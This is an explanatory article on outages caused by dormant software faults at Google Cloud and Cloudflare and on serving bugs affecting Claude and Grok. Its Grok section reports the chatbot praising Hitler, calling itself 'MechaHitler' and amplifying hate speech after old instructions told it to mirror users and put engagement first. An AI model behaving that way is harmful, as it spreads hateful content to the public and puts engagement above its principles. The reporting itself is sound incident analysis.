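Google's developers had built a kill switch, which the company calls a red button, into the new code to turn off that one kind of policy check. Engineers were at work within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The switch was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions after about 40. Google doesn't say why an existing switch took about 15 minutes to prepare. The switch worked, and smaller regions recovered first.

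In some of the larger regions, many copies of Service Control started at about the same time during recovery and overloaded the database from which they all read their policies. Google calls this a herd effect. Full recovery in us-central1, its Iowa region, took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some of the traffic to other databases.

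Service Control lacked the usual precaution, randomised exponential backoff. A program that uses it waits a random time after each failed request before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles with each failure. If 1,000 copies of a program start together and each retries every second, a database that can answer 100 requests a second receives 1,000. Spreading the attempts at random over 16 seconds reduces the load to about 63 a second, which the database can handle.

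Like the missing error check, that gap had been harmless on ordinary days. It mattered only when the copies failed everywhere at once and all restarted together. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice did not appear for about an hour. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Google first attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a notice from another customer. Google's full report says that a policy change "was inserted" and that Google afterwards froze manual policy changes. It does not say who or what made the change, or why the fields were blank.

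### Whether a flag would have helped

Google says a feature flag would have led it to catch the problem in staging, before the code reached customers. It normally uses flags to turn on new features one region and project at a time, starting with internal projects, but it did not do so here. The claim is plausible, but it depends on someone also creating a policy that used the feature while only internal projects had it. Without such a policy in the databases, the code would have stayed idle even with the flag on everywhere, as it did during the actual rollout.

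Even then, a feature flag might have limited the damage. If Google had still been rolling out the feature when the blank fields arrived, only the regions and projects that had it should have been at risk. The most directly relevant remedy Google promised is to copy such data to its regions in stages, with enough time between them to notice trouble. This applies to any fault that new data may expose, whether or not the faulty code is behind a flag.

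Google also promised to put every change to a critical program behind a flag that is off by default. This makes releases safer but adds settings that somebody must later remove.

### What better checks on the data would have done

Of the three outages, only Google's involved malformed data. A rule rejecting policies with blank fields would have stopped the change before it spread. A test with an empty value, one of the first things a careful tester tries, would have exposed the missing error check.

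The same kind of rule would have let through the Fastly customer's setting and the airline's flight plan, because Fastly allowed the setting and the plan met the international standard. Stricter checks on incoming data would have caught them only if somebody had already known which valid data each program could not handle, and in that case repairing the program would have been simpler. NATS eventually repaired its program, and used filters to hold back similar plans until the repair was ready.

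NATS could also have learned less from a gradual release than Fastly or Google could. A configuration or a quota policy can go to a few servers first, but a flight plan is a single message about a single aircraft. This aircraft was scheduled to leave Los Angeles more than four hours before the program read its plan. NATS could not have tested the plan on a small part of the system without delaying information that controllers needed. For data of that kind, what matters is how the program handles an item it cannot process.

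Whether a system should let something through when a check fails depends on what the check is for. Google decided that Service Control should in future fail open, allowing requests through when its checks fail. The worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for a while. A flight-plan program that accepted a nonsensical route could put two aircraft at risk of colliding, but it can reject that plan and continue with the next, as the 2018 version would have done.

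## Cloudflare, July to December 2025: a dormant setting, an unreached limit and an untried kill switch

Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) estimates that Cloudflare carries roughly 20% of the world's web traffic. On the day of Google's outage in June 2025, some of Cloudflare's services failed for up to 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to Cloudflare. Within six months, the company also had three outages that began with dormant faults of its own. In July, an unrelated change activated a wrong setting that had been dormant for 38 days. In November, a data file exceeded a limit set far above its usual size. In December, engineers used a kill switch on a type of rule it had never been used on before.

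After December, Cloudflare put a repair programme ahead of all its other work, but one of the programme's changes caused another outage in February 2026.

### The resolver's addresses in the wrong list

When someone types the name of a website, a DNS resolver looks up its numerical address. Cloudflare has run a free resolver at 1.1.1.1 since 2018. If a person's resolver fails, their internet connection still works, but almost no site or app will open.

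Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 resolver runs in data centres around the world. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks that it can take traffic for a block of addresses, called a prefix. If every data centre withdraws its announcement, the resolver becomes unreachable even though its servers are still running. Some customers have to keep their data in particular regions, so Cloudflare also keeps a record, called a service topology, of which locations may announce each service's prefixes.

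On 6 June 2025, engineers accidentally included the resolver's prefixes in the topology they were preparing for a regional service that was not yet in use. The mistake changed no routes, so traffic stayed the same and no alert fired (Cloudflare, 2025).

On 14 July, engineers attached a test location to the unfinished service. The location was offline, so the change looked harmless, but it made Cloudflare's systems refresh the routing configuration worldwide. The refresh applied the incorrect entry from June, which reduced the resolver's locations from every data centre to the single offline one, and the other data centres withdrew their route announcements.

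Traffic to the resolver began to fall at 21:52 UTC, and alerts fired nine minutes later. At 22:20 engineers restored the previous configuration, which brought traffic back to about 77% of its normal level almost at once. The rest took longer because about 23% of the servers had automatically removed settings they needed to answer at those addresses. Cloudflare normally restores such settings over several hours, as a precaution, but engineers sped up the repair after trying it in test locations. The outage ended at 22:54, after 62 minutes.

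Once Cloudflare's routes had gone, engineers diagnosing the outage saw the Indian network operator Tata Communications announcing one of the resolver's prefixes. This looked like an address hijack, but it was not the cause.

Several engineers had reviewed the release, but Cloudflare sent it to every data centre at once. A staged rollout would have helped in July, because the first few locations would have stopped announcing the resolver. It would not have exposed the wrong entry in June, when the entry had no effect anywhere. That would have required a check on the entry itself, such as a rule that flags any prefix listed under two services.

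Cloudflare attributes the error partly to an older system in which staff maintained long lists of locations by hand. The company was moving to a newer system and had to keep the two in sync during the move. It promised to retire the older system and to release changes to its addresses in stages.

### A query that named a table but no database

The fault of 18 November was in Bot Management, a product that scores each request on how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person. Customers can write rules that block requests with bad scores. A machine-learning model calculates the score from "features", which are individual traits of a request. The list of features is in a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network, so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

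According to Cloudflare (2025), the program that built the file used a database query of this kind to list the features.

```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
order by name;
```

The query selects the name and type of every column in any table called `http_requests_features`. Cloudflare's database software, ClickHouse, spreads data over many machines. The `default` database contains a table that represents all the data together, and the `r0` database contains the underlying tables that store it. Until that morning, users could list only the columns in `default`.

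At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to the tables in `r0`, which they could already read indirectly. The engineers wanted to apply limits and permissions to each user separately, so that one bad query could not affect other users' queries. The same query now returned columns from both databases, as in this invented example with two features.

| Database | Column | In the answer before the change | In the answer after it |
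|---|---|---|---|
| default | header_count | yes | yes |
| default | request_rate | yes | yes |
| r0 | header_count | no | yes |
| r0 | request_rate | no | yes |

The query doesn't select the database name, so the extra rows look like duplicates. Adding the condition `AND database = 'default'` would have excluded them. The query gave the right result without that condition until the permissions changed, because users could previously see only one database.

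### From about 60 features to more than 200

The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserved memory for the features in advance because that is faster than reserving it as needed. This required a maximum number of features, which Cloudflare had set at 200 when the model used about 60. The limit also kept a faulty file from filling a server's memory. On 18 November the file contained more than 200 features.

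Cloudflare's published figures don't account for the file exceeding the 200-feature limit. Its summary says that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Further on, Cloudflare writes that the change "more than" doubled the rows in the query's answer and that this affected the number of features in the final file, but it gives no row counts. The underlying table may have had many more columns than the one in `default`, or a later step may have multiplied the repeats. If the file had only doubled, it would have fitted within the limit, and Cloudflare might have had a much less noticeable fault in its bot scores instead of an outage.

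### One proxy crashed and the other gave everyone a zero

The limit worked as intended, and the new proxy's code returned an error when the file exceeded it. The fault was in how the proxy handled that error.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, written in the programming language Rust. A Rust function that may fail returns either a value or an error, and the programmer has to decide how to handle the error. A quick way is to call `unwrap`, which extracts the value if there is one and otherwise panics, stopping that thread of the program. A simplified version of FL2's code would look like this:

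```
result = load_features(new_file)
features = result.unwrap()
```

The second line extracts the list when there are 60 features, and the program continues. With more than 200, `result` is an error and the thread panics. Visitors to sites on FL2 then got an error page. A safer second line would have kept the previous list and alerted staff whenever `result` was an error.

Customers on the old proxy saw no error pages, but the model could not produce proper scores and every request got a zero. Sites that blocked low-scoring requests as likely bots turned away large numbers of real people, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected. The old proxy failed open in that traffic still flowed, but in effect it failed closed for customers who blocked low scores. Choosing a default value therefore needs as much thought as deciding to let work continue after a failure. Cloudflare later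 proposed giving requests a passing score whenever the bot module fails.

### An outage that came and went

Engineers were changing the database permissions gradually. Each time the program rebuilt the feature file, the query ran on some part of the database, and the file was bad only if that part already had the new permissions. With a quarter of the database changed, for example, roughly one file in four would have been bad.

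Every file went to the whole network, so Cloudflare's service failed, recovered when a good file arrived and then failed again. This continued until the new permissions had reached the whole database and every file was bad. Releasing the permissions gradually did little to limit the damage because the files themselves weren't released in stages. It also made the cause harder to identify, because an internal error doesn't usually repair itself every few minutes.

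Staff suspected an attack because Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large floods of hostile traffic. Its public status page also went down, by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that somebody was attacking both, since the page runs entirely on other companies' equipment. Outside measurements suggested another cause. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025) describes error messages from servers that visitors could still reach.

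An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31 and staff began to investigate a minute later. They first saw slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service used by other Cloudflare products, and spent about an hour and a half trying to fix them. At 13:05, before they had found the cause, they moved Workers KV and Access, the login product, back to an older version of the proxy, where the same fault did less harm. By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was responsible. Engineers stopped producing new files at 14:24, and at 14:30 they sent out an earlier file and restarted the proxies. The last services recovered at 17:06.

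Other safeguards and tools made the outage worse. Cloudflare's diagnostic systems automatically add debugging information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this work used a large share of the processors' capacity and slowed responses further. The login page for Cloudflare's control panel depended on Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, which was also down, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. When service returned, the backlog of logins and retries overloaded the control panel for another 50 minutes, much as restarting programs had overloaded Google's databases in June.

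Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019. The main failure lasted about three hours, whether measured from 11:20, the start time in the post's text, or from 11:28, the start time in its timeline. The company's December repair plan gives a duration of about two hours and ten minutes, which seems to be an hour too short.

### A kill switch for a test that nobody needed

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from customers, review how each part of the proxy fails, stop error reports from overwhelming its servers, and add more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused the next outage.

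That week, researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall could keep up to 128 kilobytes of a request's main text in memory while it checked for attacks. To protect more of the affected sites, engineers were raising this limit to 1 megabyte, the default in Next.js, a common React tool. They did this in stages.

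During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool wasn't needed at the time and had no effect on customers, so they turned it off. The urgent change that customers needed was being rolled out gradually, but this second change went through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which has no stages and reaches every server within seconds.

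Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The action "execute" runs another set of rules. The testing tool used an "execute" rule to run a set of trial rules, and engineers disabled that rule with the kill switch, following the standard procedure. They had used the switch several times to stop misbehaving rules, but Cloudflare (2025) writes that nobody had applied it to an "execute" rule.

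The switch correctly stopped the trial rules from running. The old proxy then used three lines of Lua, simplified below, to collect the results of all the rules.

```
if record.action == "execute" then
    record.execute.results = all_results[record.execute.index]
end
```

`record` holds what happened to one rule. The first line checks whether the rule's action was "execute". If it was, the second line reads a number from the record's `execute` field, uses it to find the results of the other set of rules, and stores those results in the same field.

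| Rule | Value of `action` | Is there an `execute` part? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "block" rule | block | no | the program passed over the second line |
| "Block" rule turned off by the switch | block | no | the program passed over the second line |
| Working "execute" rule | execute | yes | the second line copied the results |
| "Execute" rule turned off by the switch | execute | no | the second line failed |

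The program created the `execute` part only when it ran the other set of rules. With the switch on, the record still had the action "execute" but lacked the part that the second line needed. Lua represents a missing value as `nil` and raises an error when code tries to read something inside it, so the proxy returned an error page.

The mistake had been in the code for many years. Testing the switch on one rule with each of the four actions Cloudflare mentions would have covered the case that failed. Past use of the switch gave no evidence about "execute" rules, just as CrowdStrike's earlier updates gave none about field 21. The switch's good record and written procedure may have made it seem safer than it was for this purpose.

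### Twenty-five minutes, and why Rust helped this time

The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached the whole network a minute later. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automatic alerts. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the errors stopped at 09:12, after about 25 minutes.

The outage affected sites that were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's Managed Ruleset, its standard collection of firewall rules. Nearly every request to those sites failed. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled, although its later plan gives the figure as 28% of applications. Cloudflare's network in China was unaffected.

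FL2, which is written in Rust, did not have this error. Rust's type system tracks what kind of value each variable can hold. Programmers must state in the code that a value may be missing, and the compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects code that assumes the value is there. Lua has no such check, so the error appears only when the line runs. Cloudflare says that a strong type system prevents this kind of mistake.

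The November crash makes that less reassuring. Rust can force a programmer to decide how to handle a missing value or an error, but the programmer may still choose badly. FL2 panicked then because a programmer had chosen to stop the program in such a case. Retiring FL will remove the three Lua lines and others like them, but it will also leave every customer dependent on FL2.

Cloudflare's two separately written proxies also bear on the question that NATS faced about its backup. The two behaved differently in both outages, and in November engineers used an older version to relieve two services. But the proxies handled different customers, and in December nothing automatically moved a failing site from FL to FL2. Cloudflare had some of the benefit of a different backup by accident, because it was in the middle of a migration.

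### Promises that were unfinished in December

In its December post, Cloudflare acknowledged that the changes it had promised in November would have helped but were unfinished. Seventeen days was a short time to rebuild how the company distributed its configuration, but a temporary measure was possible much sooner. After the December outage, Cloudflare froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them. Its November post announced no such freeze, and the global configuration system stayed in ordinary use while the company reviewed it.

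Cloudflare had already promised in 2019 to release firewall rules in stages, after a single rule overloaded its servers worldwide. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan of 19 December, admits that the company still did not handle configuration changes as carefully as software. It adds that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

The plan's full name was "Code Orange: Fail Small". At Cloudflare, a Code Orange takes priority over all other work, and the company had declared only one before. Cloudflare set three goals for the end of March 2026. Configuration changes would go out gradually, with automatic checks that could reverse them. Teams would decide in advance how each system should behave when something it relied on failed. The company would improve emergency access to its own tools.

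That access had been a problem in both outages, as in 2019. Security systems again kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal tools depended on the failing network. The plan doesn't give the length of the resulting delays. In December, engineers took 21 minutes after the first alerts to reverse a change they had made three minutes before those alerts, so slow access could explain a good part of the delay.

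### Keeping the old configuration

In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. The work had finished at least a week after the March deadline, since it included an emergency drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff. The company also set up backup logins for 18 important internal services, whose previous emergency routes only a handful of people could use.

A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes into a package, releases it in steps, monitors the effect and rolls it back if something fails. It can handle a data file like November's or a control setting like December's. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. Customers' own changes are a separate matter, since the December plan presented their instant delivery as a feature.

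The programme also introduced an order of preference for how systems fail. A system should first "fail stale", rejecting new configuration it cannot use and continuing with the last version that worked. If there is no usable old version, it should fail open or fail closed, a choice its designers must have made in advance according to whether reduced service is better than none.

Failing stale would have worked easily in the November outage. The proxy would have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous list of features, so at worst the bot scores would have been slightly out of date. On a newly started server with no earlier file, the proxy would have let requests through without a proper score. Cloudflare says that under its new procedures, an early stage of the release would also have caught the bad file after it had affected only a small share of traffic.

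Failing stale would have helped less in December because the setting that turned off the testing tool was valid. There was no bad file to reject, and the error appeared only when the old proxy processed a request. Cloudflare would have needed to recognise from the errors that the new setting was harmful and then restore the old one, which Snapstone's staged release is meant to do.

Data also becomes less useful with age. NATS had in effect failed stale in 2023, when it relied on stored flight plans. An hour-old list of features for bot detection is probably nearly as good as a new one, but an hour-old list of people allowed to log in might still admit someone whose access the company has just withdrawn. The resolver is a better example of the benefits. On 5 May 2026 the operator of Germany's .de domain published faulty security signatures, which made millions of domains unreachable, and Cloudflare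 reports that serving old answers reduced the effect on users of 1.1.1.1.

Cloudflare wrote mandatory coding rules to stop engineers from repeating the same mistakes, and AI reviewers flag departures from them for people to examine. One rule forbids `unwrap` outside tests and one type of build file. Cloudflare says reviewers enforcing such rules would have rejected the code behind both outages before release. That is plausible for the `unwrap` in November, although the query without a filter might have passed. To catch the December fault, the rules would have had to exist when somebody wrote the Lua lines, many years earlier. Reviewing new changes doesn't catch faults in old code that nobody edits, so the safeguard is weakest for dormant faults unless Cloudflare also searches its existing code. The company says it applies the rules to its entire codebase, but it does not report what a search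 of the old code found.

### February 2026: the clean-up task that asked for everything

Two outages interrupted the programme. On 22 January 2026 an error in an automated routing configuration made a router in Miami announce routes it should not have. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, write that the leak lasted 25 minutes and pulled other organisations' traffic through Miami.

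The February outage came directly from the repair work. Some customers bring their own blocks of IP addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces these to the rest of the internet. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, staff did part of the work by hand. The repair programme aimed to replace risky manual steps, so engineers wrote a task to regularly find and remove prefixes awaiting deletion.

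*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the relevant code. The task sent the request `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, which names the setting `pending_delete` but gives it no value. The server's code worked roughly like this.

```
if pending_delete has a value that is not empty:
    return the prefixes awaiting deletion
otherwise:
    return all prefixes
```

A request ending in `pending_delete=true` would have returned the short list. Because the parameter had no value, the server treated the request as an ordinary one and returned every prefix, and the task began to delete them all. The server could have rejected the incomplete request. An overlong list would do little harm to someone only reading it, but the task used the list to decide what to delete.

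The task started at 17:56 UTC on 20 February, ten minutes after its release. It deleted prefixes one after another, which limited the damage. An engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest in about another two and a half hours. Some customers restored their own service through the control panel. About 300 prefixes took until 23:03 to restore, because the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products.

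Cloudflare says the outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) notes that an independent tracker lists 5 hours and 7 minutes.

Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow but not the task running on its own, and the invented data in the test environment did not reveal the problem. The fault was not dormant for long in the live system, since the new task failed on its first run. In its repair work, Cloudflare had automated a risky manual job before it finished the safeguards that would have contained a mistake in the automation. After the July outage, the company had promised to stage changes to its addressing systems, but seven months later changes to customers' addresses still took effect immediately across the network.

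Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare will add a circuit breaker that stops a process when it withdraws too many prefixes too quickly. This does not depend on anyone foreseeing an empty value, but it will be another rarely used control that needs regular drills.

### Since the programme ended

Cloudflare has had several smaller faults since then. A problem with the way it bundled some security certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, lasted from 31 May to 3 June 2026. The same kind of problem returned on 5 June and took about ten hours to repair after engineers identified it, according to Tech Times. The next day, a hardware failure in Dallas caused errors for 20 minutes, mostly for traffic through that city.

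The control panel and related services had faults on 12 June, according to Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026), and again on 26 November, shortly before Black Friday. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reports that the November fault affected a small group of customers. Cloudflare kept delivering and protecting websites both times. The public reports do not show whether any of these faults had been dormant.

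As of late October 2026, Cloudflare had listed no outage reports after February about a failure of its own. Even if it had no worldwide outage in the six months after the programme ended, that would be weak evidence that the repairs work. Between July 2019 and December 2025, a period of about 6.4 years, it had two outages on the scale that led to the programme. If such outages came at random at that rate, a six-month period would pass without one about 86% of the time, even without repairs.

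A record of harmful changes that the new system caught would be better evidence. Cloudflare reports that its release process for Workers, the service that runs customers' programs, started more than 50 times in one week that spring, but it does not say how many of those releases the system reversed.

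## Claude and Grok, 2025 and 2026: old code and hidden bugs in the software that serves models

Software that serves AI models can fail without showing an error, because the service keeps answering and only the answers get worse. In August and September 2025, Anthropic needed weeks to trace complaints about its Claude models to three separate bugs. An old workaround had hidden one of them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X after an update restored discarded instructions. In spring 2026, Anthropic found a bug in its programming tool that started only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

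### What runs between a model and its user

A language model is a large set of numbers learned in training. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Other software turns those probabilities into a service. A router sends each request to a server. A sampler picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again for the next one. The company usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. A product such as a coding assistant also has code that controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

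A fault in any of these parts can make a model seem less intelligent even though its weights have not changed. Engineers may also have many settings to check. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that when users of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, complained about its work in autumn 2025, engineers removed more than 60 feature flags to simplify their search for the cause and had another 80 to go. If all 140 were on/off flags, they had 38,920 possible pairs of settings, compared with 760 for twenty flags.

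### Three bugs in Claude at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three makers, including Google's TPUs (processors for AI work), and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that overlapped that summer.

| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent short requests to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | fix released from 4 September |
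| A wrong setting on TPU servers produced stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | rolled back from 4 September |

At first the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, 24 days after the fault began, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

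Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic does not explain why the servers for long texts gave worse answers to short requests.

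The second fault was easier to see. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors.

### Choosing among five tokens

The third fault was in the sampler. Suppose Claude has to continue "The capital of France is" and only five tokens are possible.

| Token | Probability | Chance of selection, correct sampler | Chance if "Paris" goes missing |
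|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 90.5% | 0 |
| the | 5% | 5.0% | 50% |
| a | 3% | 3.0% | 30% |
| Lyon | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| located | 0.5% | 0 | 5% |

Samplers leave out very unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so with k = 4 it drops "located". Claude's sampler uses a related rule, top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. Here the first three add up to 98% and the fourth brings the total to 99.5%, so a 99% threshold also drops only "located". The sampler scales up the probabilities of the remaining four to total 100% and draws one token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the sampler should always take the most probable token.

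Both rules need the most probable tokens in order. A real model has many thousands of tokens, and Claude's probabilities are spread over tens of chips, so sorting them all takes time. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which is faster but may make mistakes among the least probable tokens. A simple version would divide the tokens into four groups and keep the most probable token in each. If "a" and "Lyon" shared a group and the other three tokens had one each, the program would keep "located" and lose "Lyon". Losing "Lyon" does little harm, and the program would always keep "Paris" because no other token in its group could be more probable.

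The bug sometimes made the real operation drop the most probable token, as in the last column of the table. Half of the time, the invented sentence would then begin "The capital of France is the", which Claude could still continue correctly with "city of Paris". Code often has only one correct next token, so dropping it does more damage.

### The workaround that hid a second fault

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared on TPUs when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround, and in August 2025 they found that rounding was a cause.

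Claude's models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores 0.45 as about 0.4492. The compiler may switch some steps to a more precise 32-bit format, which the TPU's processor handles faster, and a flag that permits this is on by default. Different steps can therefore have different values for the same probability. Anthropic's code is more complicated, but suppose a program keeps only tokens at least as probable as the best one. If one step records the best probability as 0.45 and the next step uses 0.4492 for the same token, the program discards the best token.

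On 26 August Anthropic released new sampling code that dealt with the rounding. The engineers removed the workaround at the same time because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation, which no one had noticed. That bug gave completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

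Cloudflare's engineers removed their processor limit in 2019 by mistake, and the supplier of the UK's flight-plan program left out a check that NATS had never known about. Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround on purpose, after finding a correct explanation of why they had needed it. This is harder to guard against because two faults can have the same symptom, and a workaround that suppresses the symptom hides both. Finding one cause therefore doesn't show that the workaround is safe to remove.

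Anthropic's engineers might have caught the bug by comparing the TPU's choices with those of an ordinary processor. A short program they later wrote to demonstrate the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. But they would have needed to test the right batch sizes, and even then they might have missed the bug, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

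To fix the bug, Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other steps to 32-bit precision. The engineers had used the approximation because the exact method was much slower. While investigating, they found that this was no longer true, and the switch reduced efficiency only slightly. Anthropic does not say how long the approximation had been unnecessary.

### Why nobody was sure for weeks

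Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, when the complaints persisted and became more frequent. On 9 September, the company described two of the bugs as resolved in its *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later it added that the sampling bug had also affected Opus 3, and it rolled back the code for that model too. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution. It gives no figure for the share of requests affected.

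A staged rollout can find a crash as soon as one request triggers it and somebody notices. Anthropic did release changes to small groups first, but a fault that makes answers worse is harder to find. One poor answer proves little, since a working model also gives poor answers, so finding the fault takes statistics. Suppose that Claude normally gets 70% of test questions right and that sending a question to the wrong server lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. The test would need roughly 330,000 questions before the fall was twice the usual chance variation.

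At the 16% peak, the same calculation gives a 3.2-point fall, which about 820 questions would be enough to detect if they passed through the live router. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier tests would have missed the routing fault however many questions they used.

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which raises its test scores. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

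Some scepticism about such complaints was reasonable. Willison, commenting on an early notice about Opus in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, wrote that they often turn out to be unfounded. Many users suspected that companies quietly weaken their models to save money. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check that claim directly, but three identified bugs, with dates and repairs, explain the complaints well enough without assuming deliberate weakening.

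### Grok and the discarded instructions

People on X can ask Grok a question by mentioning @grok in a post. On 8 July 2025 the account praised Hitler in replies, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company published an explanation late that Friday.

xAI (2025) wrote that it had updated code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which the company no longer intended to use, to those the model received. The underlying model had not changed, and xAI's other services that used Grok models were unaffected. The company switched the account off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, some 16 hours after the update.

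Several of the eleven old instructions were innocuous, such as replying in the language of the post. To find the harmful ones, xAI experimented with removing parts of the instructions, and it blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI found that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its other principles and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

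The Grok incident closely resembles Knight Capital's reused flag. Both firms had left something they no longer used in a live system, and a change to another part of the system reactivated it. Knight's old function had a broken counter, but nothing in xAI's account suggests that the old instructions were broken, and the model followed them. Instructions can still go out of date, since a newer model may take an old line more literally than the model it was written for. Musk had announced an improved Grok a few days earlier. xAI does not say which model the deprecated lines were written for, or whether they had ever caused trouble while in regular use.

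Disabling the account worked as a kill switch. However, xAI says it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so at least three hours passed before it disabled the account.

### What xAI left out

xAI does not give the purpose of the update, the condition that made the code add the old lines, or their age. It also describes its testing only in general. New versions of the model go through evaluations, first alone and then connected to the @grok account, with tests of the system prompt. The July update was a change to the surrounding code, and xAI does not say whether it went through the same tests.

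In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), lawmakers asked whether xAI had followed its usual process before the July release and whether its evaluations had shown any warning signs. They also asked what had come of a promise xAI made after an earlier incident. In May 2025 Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, as described in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that nobody would be able to change prompts again without review.

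A review of prompt edits might not have caught the July fault, because a code change brought in the old lines. xAI had also begun publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, but a published prompt doesn't show what a program adds to it later.

xAI's statement does not mention another possible explanation. The weekend before the incident, the company had added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. It removed the line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Messing, an expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, doubted that this line was the cause. It may have acted together with the deprecated lines, which encouraged similar behavior. The deprecated lines can't have caused anything Grok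 wrote before 11 p.m. on 7 July, so an hourly count of offensive replies would help to separate the two explanations, but xAI's statement doesn't include one.

### Claude Code and the hour's break

In March and April 2026 users again complained about Claude, this time mainly about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes and said that its API was unaffected.

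Two of the changes worked as Anthropic intended but had side effects it had misjudged. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Users found Claude less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

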